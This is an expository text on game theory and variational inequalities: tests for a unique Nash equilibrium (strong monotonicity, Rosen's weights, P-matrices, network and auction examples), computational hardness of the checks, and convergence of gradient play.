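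The same argument with μ = 0 shows that F is monotone exactly when S has no negative eigenvalue anywhere. Positive eigenvalues everywhere guarantee strict monotonicity but aren't necessary for it, since x³ is strictly monotone even though its derivative is zero at 0. They also don't always guarantee strong monotonicity. The derivative of e^x is positive everywhere but comes arbitrarily close to zero, so no μ > 0 works. Positive eigenvalues do guarantee strong monotonicity when F is linear, because J is then the same at every profile, or when X is closed and bounded, because the smallest eigenvalue then has a positive minimum over X.

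For two players who each choose one number,

vᵀJv = J₁₁v₁² + (J₁₂ + J₂₁)v₁v₂ + J₂₂v₂².

J₁₁ and J₂₂ are the players' effects on their own marginal costs, which are the components of F. J₁₂ and J₂₁ are the cross-effects, and only their sum matters. The expression is positive for every non-zero v when J₁₁ and J₂₂ are positive and their product exceeds the square of the average cross-effect. In the test game both own effects are 1, so μ = 1 − |b + c|/2 whenever this is positive. With b = 10 and c = −10, the cross-effects are ten times as large as the own effects, but μ = 1 because they cancel.

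In the two-firm market the own effects are 2 and the cross-effects are 1, so the eigenvalues of S are 1 and 3. With N identical firms in the same market,

vᵀJv = (v₁² + … + v_N²) + (v₁ + … + v_N)².

This is never less than |v|², so μ remains 1 however many firms enter. With ten firms, each firm's marginal cost has one own effect of 2 and nine cross-effects of 1. The cross-effects together exceed the own effect only when the other firms change output in the same direction. If all ten raise output together, the cross-effects reinforce the own effects.

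### What the constant is worth

The constant μ also limits how far the players can be from equilibrium. Let x* be the solution and x any feasible profile. Then

μ|x − x*|² ≤ ⟨F(x) − F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ |F(x)| |x − x*|.

The middle step uses the VI at x*. Dividing by |x − x*| gives

|x − x*| ≤ |F(x)|/μ.

The slopes at the current profile are therefore enough to bound its distance from the equilibrium, even when the equilibrium is unknown. *Variational Inequalities Governed By Merely Continuous and Strongly Pseudomonotone Operators* (Kha and Khanh, 2018) proves this bound under a weaker condition than strong monotonicity and suggests using it to decide when to stop an algorithm.

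A lower bound needs a limit on how quickly F can change. F has Lipschitz constant L if |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. For the two firms, L = 3, the largest eigenvalue of J. Since F(4, 4) = 0, the distance from the equilibrium (4, 4) lies between |F|/3 and |F|. Both limits are attainable:

| Outputs | F | Length of F | Distance to (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
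| (5, 4) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 1.41 |

Moving to (5, 3) shifts one unit of output from firm 2 to firm 1 and leaves the price unchanged, so the slopes change only a little. Moving to (5, 5) is a step of the same length, but it lowers the price by 2, and the slopes change three times as much.

When a constraint is active at equilibrium, the upper bound still holds but is less useful, because F(x*) need not be zero. In the market where firm 1 can make at most 3 units, F = (−1.5, 0) at the equilibrium (3, 4.5), so the bound there is 1.5 although the true distance is 0. Kha and Khanh quote a standard alternative, which replaces |F(x)| by the distance that one step of gradient play with step size 1 would cover:

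|x − x*| ≤ ((L + 1)/μ) |x − P(x − F(x))|.

From (3, 4.4), such a step leads to (3, 4.6), a move of 0.2. The bound is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, compared with 1.61 from the simpler formula and a true distance of 0.1. This bound shrinks to zero as the players approach equilibrium.

A similar argument limits how far the equilibrium itself moves when the game changes. Suppose the true pseudo-gradient is G, which differs from F by at most d at every profile, and let y* solve the VI for G. The VI for F at x* gives ⟨F(x*), x* − y*⟩ ≤ 0, and the VI for G at y* gives ⟨G(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≥ 0. Hence

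μ|x* − y*|² ≤ ⟨F(x*) − F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≤ ⟨G(y*) − F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≤ d|x* − y*|,

and the equilibrium moves by at most d/μ. G itself does not have to be monotone. An analyst who has estimated every player's marginal cost with a total error of at most d can therefore trust the computed equilibrium to within d/μ.

If firm 1's unit cost rises from 2 to 2.3, then d = 0.3 and the equilibrium moves from (4, 4) to (3.8, 4.1), a distance of 0.22. If firm 2's unit cost also falls by 0.3, then d = 0.42 and the equilibrium moves to (3.7, 4.3), a distance of 0.42, which is exactly the bound.

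With weaker monotonicity, small errors can move the solution further. *Shape optimisation for a class of semilinear variational inequalities* (2016) replaces |x − y|² in the definition of strong monotonicity with |x − y|^p and shows that an error of size d then moves the solution by at most a constant times d^(1/(p − 1)). For F(x) = x³ the right exponent is p = 4, and the solution of x³ = d is the cube root of d, so an error of 0.001 moves the solution by 0.1. If F is only monotone, a small change can remove the equilibrium, as happens in the test game with b = c = −1 if player 2 wants y to exceed x by even a tiny amount.

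### Rosen's weights

Monotonicity depends on the units in which the players measure their costs. If firm 2 counts in cents and firm 1 in euros, the pseudo-gradient becomes

F = (2q1 + q2 − 12, 100(q1 + 2q2 − 12)).

Neither firm's best reply changes, and (4, 4) is still the only equilibrium. But suppose firm 1 makes one unit less and firm 2 makes a quarter of a unit more. Firm 1's slope changes by −1.75 and firm 2's by −50, so the inner product is 1.75 − 12.5 = −10.75. This is negative, so the game is no longer monotone. In this market, strong monotonicity holds only if the factor on firm 2's cost is between about 0.07 and 13.9.

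The weights r_i that Rosen used to define normalised equilibria also solve this problem. Let F_r be the weighted pseudo-gradient with entries r_i∇ᵢf_i. Rosen worked with payoffs to be maximised and called a game diagonally strictly concave for the weights r if, in the terms used here, F_r is strictly monotone. When the players' feasible sets are separate, the weights do not change the equilibria, so one set of weights that makes F_r strictly monotone is enough to prove uniqueness.

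Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium*, restate Rosen's main results. The first two require closed, bounded and convex sets of profiles, and costs that are convex in each player's own action:

- **Theorem 1:** the existence result from the previous section.
- **Theorem 2:** if the feasible sets are separate and F_r is strictly monotone for some positive weights r, the equilibrium is unique.
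- **Theorem 4:** if the players share constraints and F_r is strictly monotone for given weights r, there is at most one normalised equilibrium for those weights.
- **Theorem 6:** F_r is strictly monotone if RJ + JᵀR is positive definite at every profile, where R is the diagonal matrix of the weights.

Altman and colleagues add that the uniqueness proof also works on unbounded sets, provided an equilibrium exists. It may not exist, since e^x, for example, is strictly convex but has no minimum on the real line. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) links the matrix condition to diagonal stability, a closely related property from control theory that holds when some positive diagonal matrix R makes RJ + JᵀR positive definite. Rosen also studied whether players who gradually adjust their actions reach the equilibrium, which a later section covers.

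Theorem 4 explains why each choice of weights selected exactly one split in the resource game from the previous section. The game's weighted Jacobian has r₁ and r₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is positive definite for all positive weights.

### A game that needs weights

Like the case b = 4 from the first section, the test game with b = 5 and c = 0 has (0, 0) as its only equilibrium but is not monotone. Here F = (x + 5y, y), and the eigenvalues of S are −1.5 and 3.5. If player 1 raises x by 1 and player 2 lowers y by 1, player 1's slope changes by −4 and player 2's by −1, so the inner product is −4 + 1 = −3.

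Now give player 1 the weight 1 and player 2 the weight k. For a displacement v,

vᵀRJv = v₁² + 5v₁v₂ + kv₂² = (v₁ + 2.5v₂)² + (k − 6.25)v₂².

This is positive for every non-zero v exactly when k > 6.25, so the game is strongly monotone once player 2's weight exceeds 6.25 times player 1's. Player 1 has no effect on player 2's slope, so raising player 2's weight increases only the v₂² term, which outweighs player 2's effect on player 1's slope once the weight is large enough.

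| Player 2's weight k | Smallest eigenvalue of the weighted S |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 |
| 6.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 13 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

The error bounds still apply, but they use the weighted slopes. If player 2's slope is wrong by d and k = 13, the weighted pseudo-gradient is wrong by 13d, and the equilibrium moves by at most 13d/0.5 = 26d. It actually moves by about 5.1d, because y shifts by d and x by 5d in the opposite direction.

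For the test game in general, suitable weights exist exactly when bc < 1. The condition for positive definiteness is (b + kc)² < 4k, which we can rewrite as

(b − kc)² < 4k(1 − bc).

Some k satisfies the condition exactly when bc is less than 1. For example, if bc is less than 1 and b and c have the same sign, k = b/c makes the left side zero.

Games that fail this test can have several equilibria. With b = c = 2 and no limits on the actions, (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. If both players must choose numbers between −1 and 1, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are also equilibria. When bc < 1, there is only one equilibrium under any such limits, because strong monotonicity gives exactly one solution on every closed convex set.

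In other games the matrix criterion can fail even though the equilibrium is unique. Altman and colleagues consider two players who submit bids b₁ and b₂ for a divisible good and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Player 1's cost is b₁ − b₁/(b₁ + b₂), and player 2's is the same with the roles exchanged. The unique equilibrium is a bid of 1/4 from each. If player 2 bids nothing, player 1 gets the whole good for any positive bid, so the slope of player 1's cost is always 1. The matrix then has a zero on its diagonal, and no choice of weights makes it positive definite.

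The failure occurs only at bids of zero. When both bids are positive and the weights are equal, the cross-effects have opposite signs and cancel, and the own effects, 2b₂/(b₁ + b₂)³ and 2b₁/(b₁ + b₂)³, are positive. The uniqueness proof therefore works on the set of positive bids. No equilibrium lies outside this set, because a player whose opponent bids zero always prefers a smaller positive bid. Altman and colleagues generalise Rosen's condition to players who value their shares in more complicated ways. The next section compares other tests weaker than monotonicity.

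Researchers still use Rosen's theorems directly when the condition is easy to verify. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves that its game has a unique equilibrium by checking diagonal strict concavity with equal weights and then citing Theorems 1 and 2. The condition can be much harder to verify in nonlinear games, because the matrix must be positive definite at every profile. *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems* (2023) applies the condition with equal weights to a game in which each player sets one parameter, and finds that it does not hold in general. In extensive numerical tests, it always held when the matrix describing the system was symmetric and diagonally dominant with negative diagonal entries. There is still no proof for an arbitrary number of players, so uniqueness for these systems remains a conjecture.

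## How can one tell whether a game has a single equilibrium?

A game has exactly one equilibrium if the eigenvalues of S, the symmetric part of the game Jacobian J, stay above some positive number μ at every strategy profile. One can verify this condition by hand for some families of games. For others, the condition fails even though the equilibrium is unique, and for still others it takes too long to check.

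### Market and potential games

In the market for a single good, μ is 1 for any number of firms. With n firms, J is the identity matrix plus a matrix of ones, and its eigenvalues are 1 and n + 1. The firms' unit costs do not appear in J, so μ is 1 even if those costs differ. If marginal costs rise with output, the diagonal entries of J are larger and μ is at least 1.

Now let the products differ, so that firm i's price is 14 − q_i − g times the total output of the other firms. J then has 2 on the diagonal and g elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 2 − g and 2 + (n − 1)g. If the products are substitutes, with g between 0 and 1, the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 for any number of firms. If they are complements, so that each firm's sales raise the others' prices, g is negative and each added firm lowers 2 + (n − 1)g. With g = −0.2, this eigenvalue is 0.2 for ten firms and zero for eleven.

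J is symmetric in both markets, so F is the gradient of a single function Ψ, called a potential. S is then the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, and the game is strongly monotone exactly when Ψ is strongly convex, with the same constant.

Rosen's weights extend this shortcut. If positive weights make r_iJ_ij equal to r_jJ_ji for every pair of players, the weighted pseudo-gradient has a potential even when F does not. In the test game, such weights exist whenever b and c have the same sign. With three players, matching signs are not enough. Multiplying the conditions for the three pairs shows that the cross-effects must also have the same product in both directions around the loop, so J₁₂J₂₃J₃₁ = J₁₃J₃₂J₂₁.

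### Network games

In a network game, each player responds to a weighted sum of their neighbours' actions. Player i's cost is

x_i²/2 + K_i x_i z_i − a_i x_i, where z_i = Σ G_ij x_j.

The number G_ij ≥ 0 measures how strongly player j influences player i. If K_i is positive, player i does less when the neighbours do more, as when they share a public garden's benefits. If K_i is negative, player i does more when they do more, as when people follow a fashion. J = I + KG, where I is the identity matrix and K is the diagonal matrix of the K_i.

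Parise and Ozdaglar replace the eigenvalue test on J by conditions of the form

κ₁ − κ₂ w(G) > 0,

where κ₁ is the smallest own effect of any player, κ₂ is the largest effect of a neighbour sum, and w(G) is one number that describes the network. With the cost above, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ is the largest |K_i|. They use three choices of w:

- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which G can stretch a vector.
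- The infinity norm is the largest row sum of G, which is the total influence on the most influenced player.
- The size of the smallest eigenvalue of G makes sense as a test only when influence is symmetric.

| Network of four players | Spectral norm | Infinity norm | Size of smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone influences everyone | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ring, influence in both directions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
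| One leader influences three followers | 1.73 | 1 | does not apply |

The spectral-norm condition gives the strongest result, strong monotonicity with constant κ₁ − κ₂ w(G), whatever the signs of the K_i. In a complete network, however, the coupling it allows shrinks as players join. The smallest eigenvalue of a complete network is always −1, so the condition based on it does not tighten with size. With ten players and every K_i = 0.5, the eigenvalue condition gives μ = 0.5, while the spectral-norm expression is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5.

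The smallest-eigenvalue condition guarantees a single equilibrium only when the players' actions are substitutes. For example, suppose the network is complete, every K_i is −1/(N − 1) and every a_i is zero. Each player then wants to match the average of the others, so every profile in which all players choose the same non-negative number is an equilibrium. The condition still holds for N > 2, because 1 − 1/(N − 1) is positive.

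With substitutes and equal K_i, the condition makes the game strongly monotone. If the K_i differ, the equilibrium is still unique when each player chooses one number, but monotonicity can fail. In an example from Parise and Ozdaglar, ten players form a complete network, nine with K_i = 0.1 and one with K_i = 0.9, and the smallest eigenvalue of S is about −0.15. Monotonicity fails because of how the players' payoffs are scaled. Weighting each player by 1/K_i turns J into the symmetric, positive definite matrix K⁻¹ + G, so the weighted game has a strongly convex potential.

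The infinity norm helps when influence runs mostly one way. Parise and Ozdaglar consider a leader who influences five followers, with K_i = 0.9. Nobody influences the leader, so the leader's choice is fixed and determines the followers' choices, which makes the equilibrium unique. The infinity-norm condition holds, since 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, but the condition on S fails because its smallest eigenvalue is just below zero. In another of their examples, the players' actions are complements and one trend-setter influences the rest much more than anyone else does. The spectral-norm condition guarantees uniqueness for coupling strengths up to 0.57, and the infinity-norm condition does so up to 0.83.

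Players may also choose several numbers at once. In one model, each person has limited time and decides how much effort to put into two activities, such as crime and education. Here κ₁ = 1 − |β|, where β measures how strongly one activity makes the other more or less attractive to the same person. If β = 0.4 and κ₂ = 0.2, the equilibrium is unique on every network whose spectral norm is below 3.

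A player can also be influenced positively by some neighbours and negatively by others, as when a buyer copies friends but avoids whatever strangers wear. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (Bracale and Michailidis, 2026) studies such consumers and gives two conditions for a unique equilibrium. One is the eigenvalue test on S. The other uses only the sizes of the influences, not their signs, and requires that changes die out as they pass from player to player. The two conditions coincide when influence is symmetric and never negative, but otherwise neither implies the other. In the test game with b = 10 and c = −10, the cross-effects cancel in S, so the first condition holds, but the second fails because a change in x returns a hundred times larger after passing through y. The second holds when b = 5 and c = 0, since a change cannot return, but the first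 fails because S has a negative eigenvalue.

### Proportional-share auctions

The auction from the previous section, in which players receive shares in proportion to their bids, is often called a Kelly auction. If bidder i values a share s at U_i(s), the cost is b_i − U_i(s_i), where s_i = b_i/B and B is the sum of all bids. Take each U_i to be increasing and concave, so that additional units are worth less and less. Rosen's condition is then hard to verify, and Altman and colleagues replace it with one that compares shares instead of bids and multiplies each bidder's slope by B. Multiplied in this way, bidder i's slope is

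B − (1 − s_i)U_i′(s_i).

The new condition requires that, for any two bid profiles with different shares, the sum over bidders of the change in s_i times the change in bidder i's rescaled slope is positive. Shares always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero and the terms in B cancel. The remaining sum is positive because (1 − s)U_i′(s) falls as s rises.

The proof of uniqueness is much like the one for strictly monotone games. At an equilibrium, the slope is zero for everyone who bids and at least zero for everyone who does not. If there were two equilibria, each bidder's product would therefore be zero or negative, which contradicts the condition unless the shares are equal. Equal shares imply equal total bids B, because B = (1 − s_i)U_i′(s_i) for everyone who bids. For two bidders with values 2s and s, this equation gives 2(1 − s₁) = s₁, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, the total is 2/3,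 and the bids are 4/9 and 2/9.

### Uniqueness without monotonicity

Strong monotonicity concerns a sum over players, but when the feasible sets are separate, uniqueness needs only one term of that sum to be positive. Suppose x* and y* are both equilibria. Each player i could move alone from x*_i to y*_i, or back, and would not gain from either move. Adding these two inequalities gives, for every player,

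⟨F_i(x*) − F_i(y*), x*_i − y*_i⟩ ≤ 0,

where F_i is player i's part of the pseudo-gradient. A second equilibrium is therefore impossible if, for any two different profiles, at least one player's term is positive. An F with this property is called a block P-function. It is a uniform block P-function if the largest term is always at least some η > 0 times the squared distance between the profiles.

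Every strongly monotone F is a uniform block P-function, because if N terms add up to at least μ|x − y|², the largest is at least μ|x − y|²/N. The uniform block P-property also ensures that an equilibrium exists on unbounded sets, by applying the argument for strong monotonicity to one player at a time.

Applying the same definition to each number separately, instead of to each player, gives a P-function. The weaker the condition, the more it demands of the feasible set:

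| Condition on F | Feasible set for which the equilibrium is unique |
|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | any closed convex set |
| Uniform block P-function | a product of the players' separate sets |
| Uniform P-function | a product of intervals, one for each number |

The last row does not cover finite games, because a player's probabilities over three moves must add up to 1 and so do not form a product of intervals.

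If F is linear, its Jacobian J is constant, and F is a uniform P-function when J is a P-matrix. A matrix is a P-matrix if all its principal minors are positive, where a principal minor is the determinant of a submatrix that keeps the same-numbered rows and columns. Equivalently, for every non-zero v there is an index i at which v_i and (Jv)_i are both positive or both negative. A nonlinear F needs a stricter test, which Parise and Ozdaglar call the uniform P-matrix condition. This test also covers matrices whose rows are taken from J at different profiles, because players' slopes can change at different rates between two profiles.

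In the test game, J has principal minors 1, 1 and 1 − bc, so it is a P-matrix exactly when bc < 1. Rosen's weights exist under the same condition, so with two players who each choose one number, the P-matrix test covers no games that the weights miss.

### A circle of three players

The two conditions separate once there are three players. Let each choose a number between −1 and 1, with costs

- player 1: x₁²/2 + kx₁x₃
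- player 2: x₂²/2 + kx₁x₂
- player 3: x₃²/2 + kx₂x₃

Three players are arranged in a circle, and each wants to do the opposite of the player before them. The pseudo-gradient is F = (x₁ + kx₃, kx₁ + x₂, kx₂ + x₃), with Jacobian J. The principal minors of J are 1 for each single player, 1 for each pair and 1 + k³ for all three, so J is a P-matrix and the equilibrium is unique for every coupling strength k > 0.

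On this cube, checking signs gives the same answer. If x₁ is positive at an equilibrium, then x₂ must be negative, so x₃ must be positive and x₁ must be negative, which is a contradiction. A negative x₁ also leads to a contradiction, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0, 0).

The eigenvalues of S are 1 + k and 1 − k/2 (twice), so the game is monotone only up to k = 2. Weights cannot extend this range. If weights (r₁, r₂, r₃) made the game strictly monotone, shifting them around the circle would also work, because the game looks the same from every position. The average of the three versions would work as well, and it gives every player equal weight, so the unweighted game would be strictly monotone too. For k > 2 the equilibrium is therefore unique even though no choice of weights makes the game monotone, but players who follow their own gradients spiral away from it, as the next section explains.

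The circle also shows why the feasible set has to be a product. If k = 4, x₃ is fixed at 0, and players 1 and 2 share the constraint x₁ + x₂ = 0, then the feasible profiles are (t, −t, 0) with −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. At these profiles F = (t, 3t, −4t), and its inner product with the direction (1, −1, 0) is −2t, so the VI has three solutions, at t = −1, 0 and 1.

Adding a fourth player to the circle changes the determinant to 1 − k⁴, which is negative for k > 1. Every player can now do the opposite of the one before them, so (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1) are equilibria, as is the origin.

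The test game with b = c = −2 on the square from −1 to 1 fails in a similar way. Reversing the sign of y turns it into the game with b = c = 2 from the previous section, so (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are all equilibria. Each cost is strongly convex in the player's own action, but between (0, 0) and (1, 1) both actions rise by 1 while both slopes fall by 1, so the product of the two changes is −1 for each player. F is therefore not a P-function, which would require a positive product for at least one player.

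### A small matrix of worst cases

Principal minors are easy to compute for three players, but a game in which 30 players each choose one number has more than a billion of them. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues, 2012) gives a test that needs less computation. It uses a matrix Υ with one row per player, even if each player controls hundreds of numbers. The diagonal entry α_i is the smallest curvature of player i's cost in their own action across all profiles. The entry in row i, column j is −β_ij, where β_ij is the strongest effect that player j has, across all profiles, on the slope of player i's cost in their own action.

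If Υ is a P-matrix, F is a uniform block P-function. To see why, let d_i be the distance that player i moves between two different profiles. Player i's own move contributes at least α_i d_i² to player i's term, and each other player j's move subtracts at most β_ij d_i d_j. The term is therefore at least d_i(Υd)_i, which is positive for at least one player because Υ is a P-matrix.

The off-diagonal entries of Υ are never positive, so there is no need to check every principal minor. It is enough to divide each β_ij by α_i and check that every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, with zeros on its diagonal, has absolute value less than 1. A simpler sufficient condition is that, for each player i, the β_ij sum to less than α_i.

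In a wireless network, each link divides its power among several frequencies to send as much data as it can. The condition limits the interference from other transmitters relative to the link's own signal. If interference from each other link is 20% of the link's own signal, the simpler condition holds for five links, where the ratios add up to 0.8, but not for six, where they add up to 1.0. Scutari and colleagues note that the condition can be too restrictive in practice, and that some channels do produce several equilibria.

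Υ discards the signs of the cross-effects, so all of them count as harmful. The table compares the tests when every action is limited to the interval from −1 to 1.

| Game | Smallest eigenvalue of S | Is Υ a P-matrix? | Is J a P-matrix? | Number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test game (5, 0) | −1.5 | yes | yes | 1 |
| Test game (10, −10) | 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| Circle, k = 0.5 | 0.75 | yes | yes | 1 |
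| Circle, k = 1.5 | 0.25 | no | yes | 1 |
| Circle, k = 3 | −0.5 | no | yes | 1 |
| Test game (−2, −2) | −1 | no | no | 3 |

None of these tests applies to costs that are not convex. *Existence of Solutions for Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (Arefizadeh and Nedić, 2026) shows that the uniform P-matrix condition and the condition on Υ both imply that each player's cost is strongly convex in their own action. As with monotone games, this follows from varying one player's action while the others stay fixed.

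They also give a weaker test, which shows that a solution exists but not that it is unique. Without constraints, a solution exists if |F(x)| grows without bound as |x| does and J is invertible wherever F is not zero. The first condition ensures that |F|² has a minimum, where its gradient 2JᵀF is zero. F must be zero there, because otherwise J would be invertible and JᵀF would not be zero.

### How hard is the check when costs are not quadratic?

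With quadratic costs, J is the same at every profile, so one eigenvalue computation shows whether the game is monotone. With cubic costs, the entries of S change linearly with the actions. If each action lies in an interval, the smallest eigenvalue of S is then lowest at a corner of the feasible box, so it is enough to check every corner. But with 20 actions the box has about a million corners, and each further action doubles the number.

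No method can avoid this kind of growth in all cases, unless P = NP. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* proves that for polynomial costs of degree three or more, deciding whether a game is monotone is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the coefficients are small whole numbers. The proof uses a 2020 result by Amir Ali Ahmadi and Georgina Hall that deciding whether a cubic polynomial p is convex on a box is strongly NP-hard. It constructs a game in which player 2 controls one of the variables of p, player 1 controls the rest, and both players have p as their cost. F is then the gradient of p, so the game is monotone exactly when p is convex. Checking the Minty condition, a weaker property defined in a later section, is also hard.

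The result concerns the worst case, and many particular games have a short proof of monotonicity. Take two players who choose x and y between −1 and 1, with costs x² + xy²/2 and y². J has rows (2, y) and (0, 2), so for a displacement (u, v) the quantity to check is 2u² + yuv + 2v². Subtracting 1.5(u² + v²) leaves

u²/2 + yuv + v²/2 = (u + yv)²/2 + (1 − y²)v²/2.

The first term on the right is a square, and the second is a square times 1 − y², which is never negative on the feasible set. Because the identity holds for all profiles, it proves that the game is strongly monotone with constant 1.5.

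A computer can search for such identities. At each level of the search, the degree of the polynomials in the identity is limited, and a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, finds the largest λ for which the search succeeds. Call it λ_ℓ at level ℓ. For costs and constraints given by polynomials on a bounded set, and under a mild technical condition, it has these properties:

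- λ_ℓ is never larger than the smallest eigenvalue of S at any profile, so a positive λ_ℓ is a valid μ.
- λ_ℓ never falls as ℓ rises, and it converges to the true smallest eigenvalue.
- Some finite level gives a positive λ_ℓ exactly when S is positive definite at every profile.

A negative λ_ℓ is inconclusive, because a higher level may succeed, and no general rule gives the level that a game needs. Each level takes polynomial time, but the problem is hard because many levels may be necessary. The monotone games for which λ_ℓ is not positive at any level form a set of zero volume among the monotone games of a given degree. This set includes familiar games such as rock-paper-scissors, but for these S is zero, so the proof is immediate.

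The same program can find the nearest game that passes at a given level, measuring distance by the largest change in any coefficient. The paper applies it to a two-player game in which one player forgets earlier moves and no equilibrium exists. The obstacle is a single term, 10x₁x₂, in that player's payoff. The program returned a monotone game at distance 10 that differs from the original by 10 in several coefficients, although deleting only that term would have given a game just as close. The new game has an equilibrium, but we can infer little from it about the original.

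Computing time limits the method to small games. On a laptop, a two-player game with costs of degree four took about 0.05 seconds, and one with costs of degree eight took 37.5 seconds. The search adds the displacement as a second set of variables, so it has twice as many variables as the game itself. The paper quotes a rule of thumb that problems of degree four or six are feasible with up to about a dozen variables.

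### Fitting monotone games to data

Often nobody knows the players' costs, and an analyst has only records of what the players did. The analyst can fit a model to these records that is monotone by construction, so there is no need to check monotonicity afterwards. In *Learning Parametric Monotone Games*, Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026) do this for games whose costs depend on outside conditions, and they require monotonicity under all conditions. Their data are samples of either the players' costs or their best replies.

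One of their methods adds a penalty to the fitting error at each sample point where the smallest eigenvalue of S is below a target. This doesn't restrict the form of the cost functions, but the fitted game may not be monotone between the sample points.

Their other method uses only costs of the form

Ψ(x) + x_i(S_i1 x_1 + … + S_iN x_N) + r_i x_i,

where Ψ is a convex function that all players share, r_i is a constant, and the numbers S_ij satisfy S_ij = −S_ji. (This matrix of S_ij is not the symmetric part S.) Terms that player i cannot influence may be added freely. The symmetric part of J is then the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which has no negative eigenvalue, so the game is monotone whatever the data. Neural networks can supply the numbers and the function Ψ for each set of outside conditions.

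This form covers every monotone game with quadratic costs, but not every monotone game, because it requires the antisymmetric part of J to be the same at all profiles. For example, the game with costs x² + xy²/2 and y² is strongly monotone, but no choice of Ψ and S_ij reproduces it, because the antisymmetric part of its J has entries y/2 and −y/2, which change with y.

The analyst imposes monotonicity here as an assumption, and the data may come from a game without it. If the analyst can ask the players for their best replies, Bemporad and Tatarenko suggest computing the equilibrium of the fitted game and checking how far each player's best reply is from it.

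*Learning monotone game-theoretic linear MPC* (2026), by the same two researchers, applies the idea to control engineering. In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. When several controllers run one plant, each with its own aim, their plans form a game. The method fits the controllers' costs by treating each recorded action as the first move of an equilibrium. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is below a chosen μ, the method increases each controller's penalty on its own changes by just enough to make up the difference. The fitted game then has a unique variational equilibrium at every step, so the control law always prescribes a single action.

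Such a correction would change the outcome of the test game (−2, −2). The smallest eigenvalue of S is −1, so reaching μ = 1/2 means adding 1.5 to each player's own effect, which gives F = (2.5x − 2y, 2.5y − 2x). The corrected game's only equilibrium is (0, 0), which would be the wrong prediction for both players if they had actually settled at (1, 1).

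## Do players who follow their own gradients reach the equilibrium?

A unique equilibrium is a useful prediction only if the players reach it. They might do so through gradient play, in which each player moves down their own gradient. In *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1951) adjusted one set of variables to increase a function and another set to decrease it. Their *Stability of the Gradient Process in n-Person Games* (1960) extended the question to games with any number of players. If F is strongly monotone and all players know their exact gradients, gradient play reaches the equilibrium as long as the steps are small enough.

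### In continuous time

Suppose the players adjust continuously, so that the profile x moves with velocity −F(x). Let D = |x − x*|² be the squared distance to the equilibrium x*. By the chain rule,

dD/dt = −2⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ −2⟨F(x) − F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ −2μD.

The first inequality holds because x* solves the VI, and the second is strong monotonicity. D therefore always falls at a rate of at least 2μ times its current size, which gives

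D(t) ≤ e^(−2μt) D(0).

The distance itself shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt).

Constraints do not weaken this result. When a player is at the edge of their feasible set and their gradient points outward, they drop the outward part of the motion. That part lies in the normal cone at x, so it makes a right or obtuse angle with the direction from x to x*, and dropping it cannot slow the approach to x*.

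In the two-firm market, μ = 1 and some starting points attain the bound. From (8, 0), where total output equals its equilibrium level but firm 1 produces all of it, the distance to (4, 4) shrinks as e^(−t). From (0, 0), where both firms produce too little, the distance shrinks faster, as e^(−3t).

The test game with b = 3 and c = −3 has F = (x + 3y, y − 3x). Player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, while player 2 wants to copy player 1 and go further. The cross-effects cancel in S, so μ = 1. In continuous time the players spiral in to the equilibrium, turning around it at 3 radians per unit of time while their distance from it shrinks as e^(−t). A full turn takes about 2.1 units of time and cuts the distance to roughly an eighth.

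### In steps

Real players and computers move in steps. Let x⁺ = P(x − hF(x)) be the profile after one step of size h from x. The equilibrium satisfies x* = P(x* − hF(x*)), and projecting two points never moves them further apart, so

|x⁺ − x*|² ≤ |x − x* − h(F(x) − F(x*))|²

= |x − x*|² − 2h⟨F(x) − F(x*), x − x*⟩ + h²|F(x) − F(x*)|²

≤ (1 − 2hμ + h²L²) |x − x*|².

The last line uses strong monotonicity for the middle term and the Lipschitz constant L for the final one. The term 2hμ is the pull towards the equilibrium. The term h²L² is the error from moving in a straight line while the slopes change, and it grows with the square of the step size.

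The factor is below 1 when 0 < h < 2μ/L² and smallest at h = μ/L², where it equals 1 − μ²/L². Sakos (2025), in *Learning with Variational Inequalities*, credits the theorem to a 1960 report by Eduardo Zarantonello. The notes also include h = 2μ/L² in the range, but the theorem fails there for the test game (3, −3).

In that game |F|² = 10(x² + y²), so L² = 10 and the endpoint is 0.2. Every inequality in the derivation becomes an equality, so the factor 1 − 2h + 10h² is exact. The table shows the players' path from (1, 0), where −F = (−1, 3) points mostly perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium.

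| Step size h | Profile after one step | Factor for squared distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | distance falls a thousandfold in 132 steps |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | players circle for ever |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.125 | distance doubles about every 12 steps |
| 1 | (0, 3) | 9 | distance triples every step |

The figure is 132 because the squared distance has to fall by a factor of a million, and 0.9 to the power 132 is just below one millionth.

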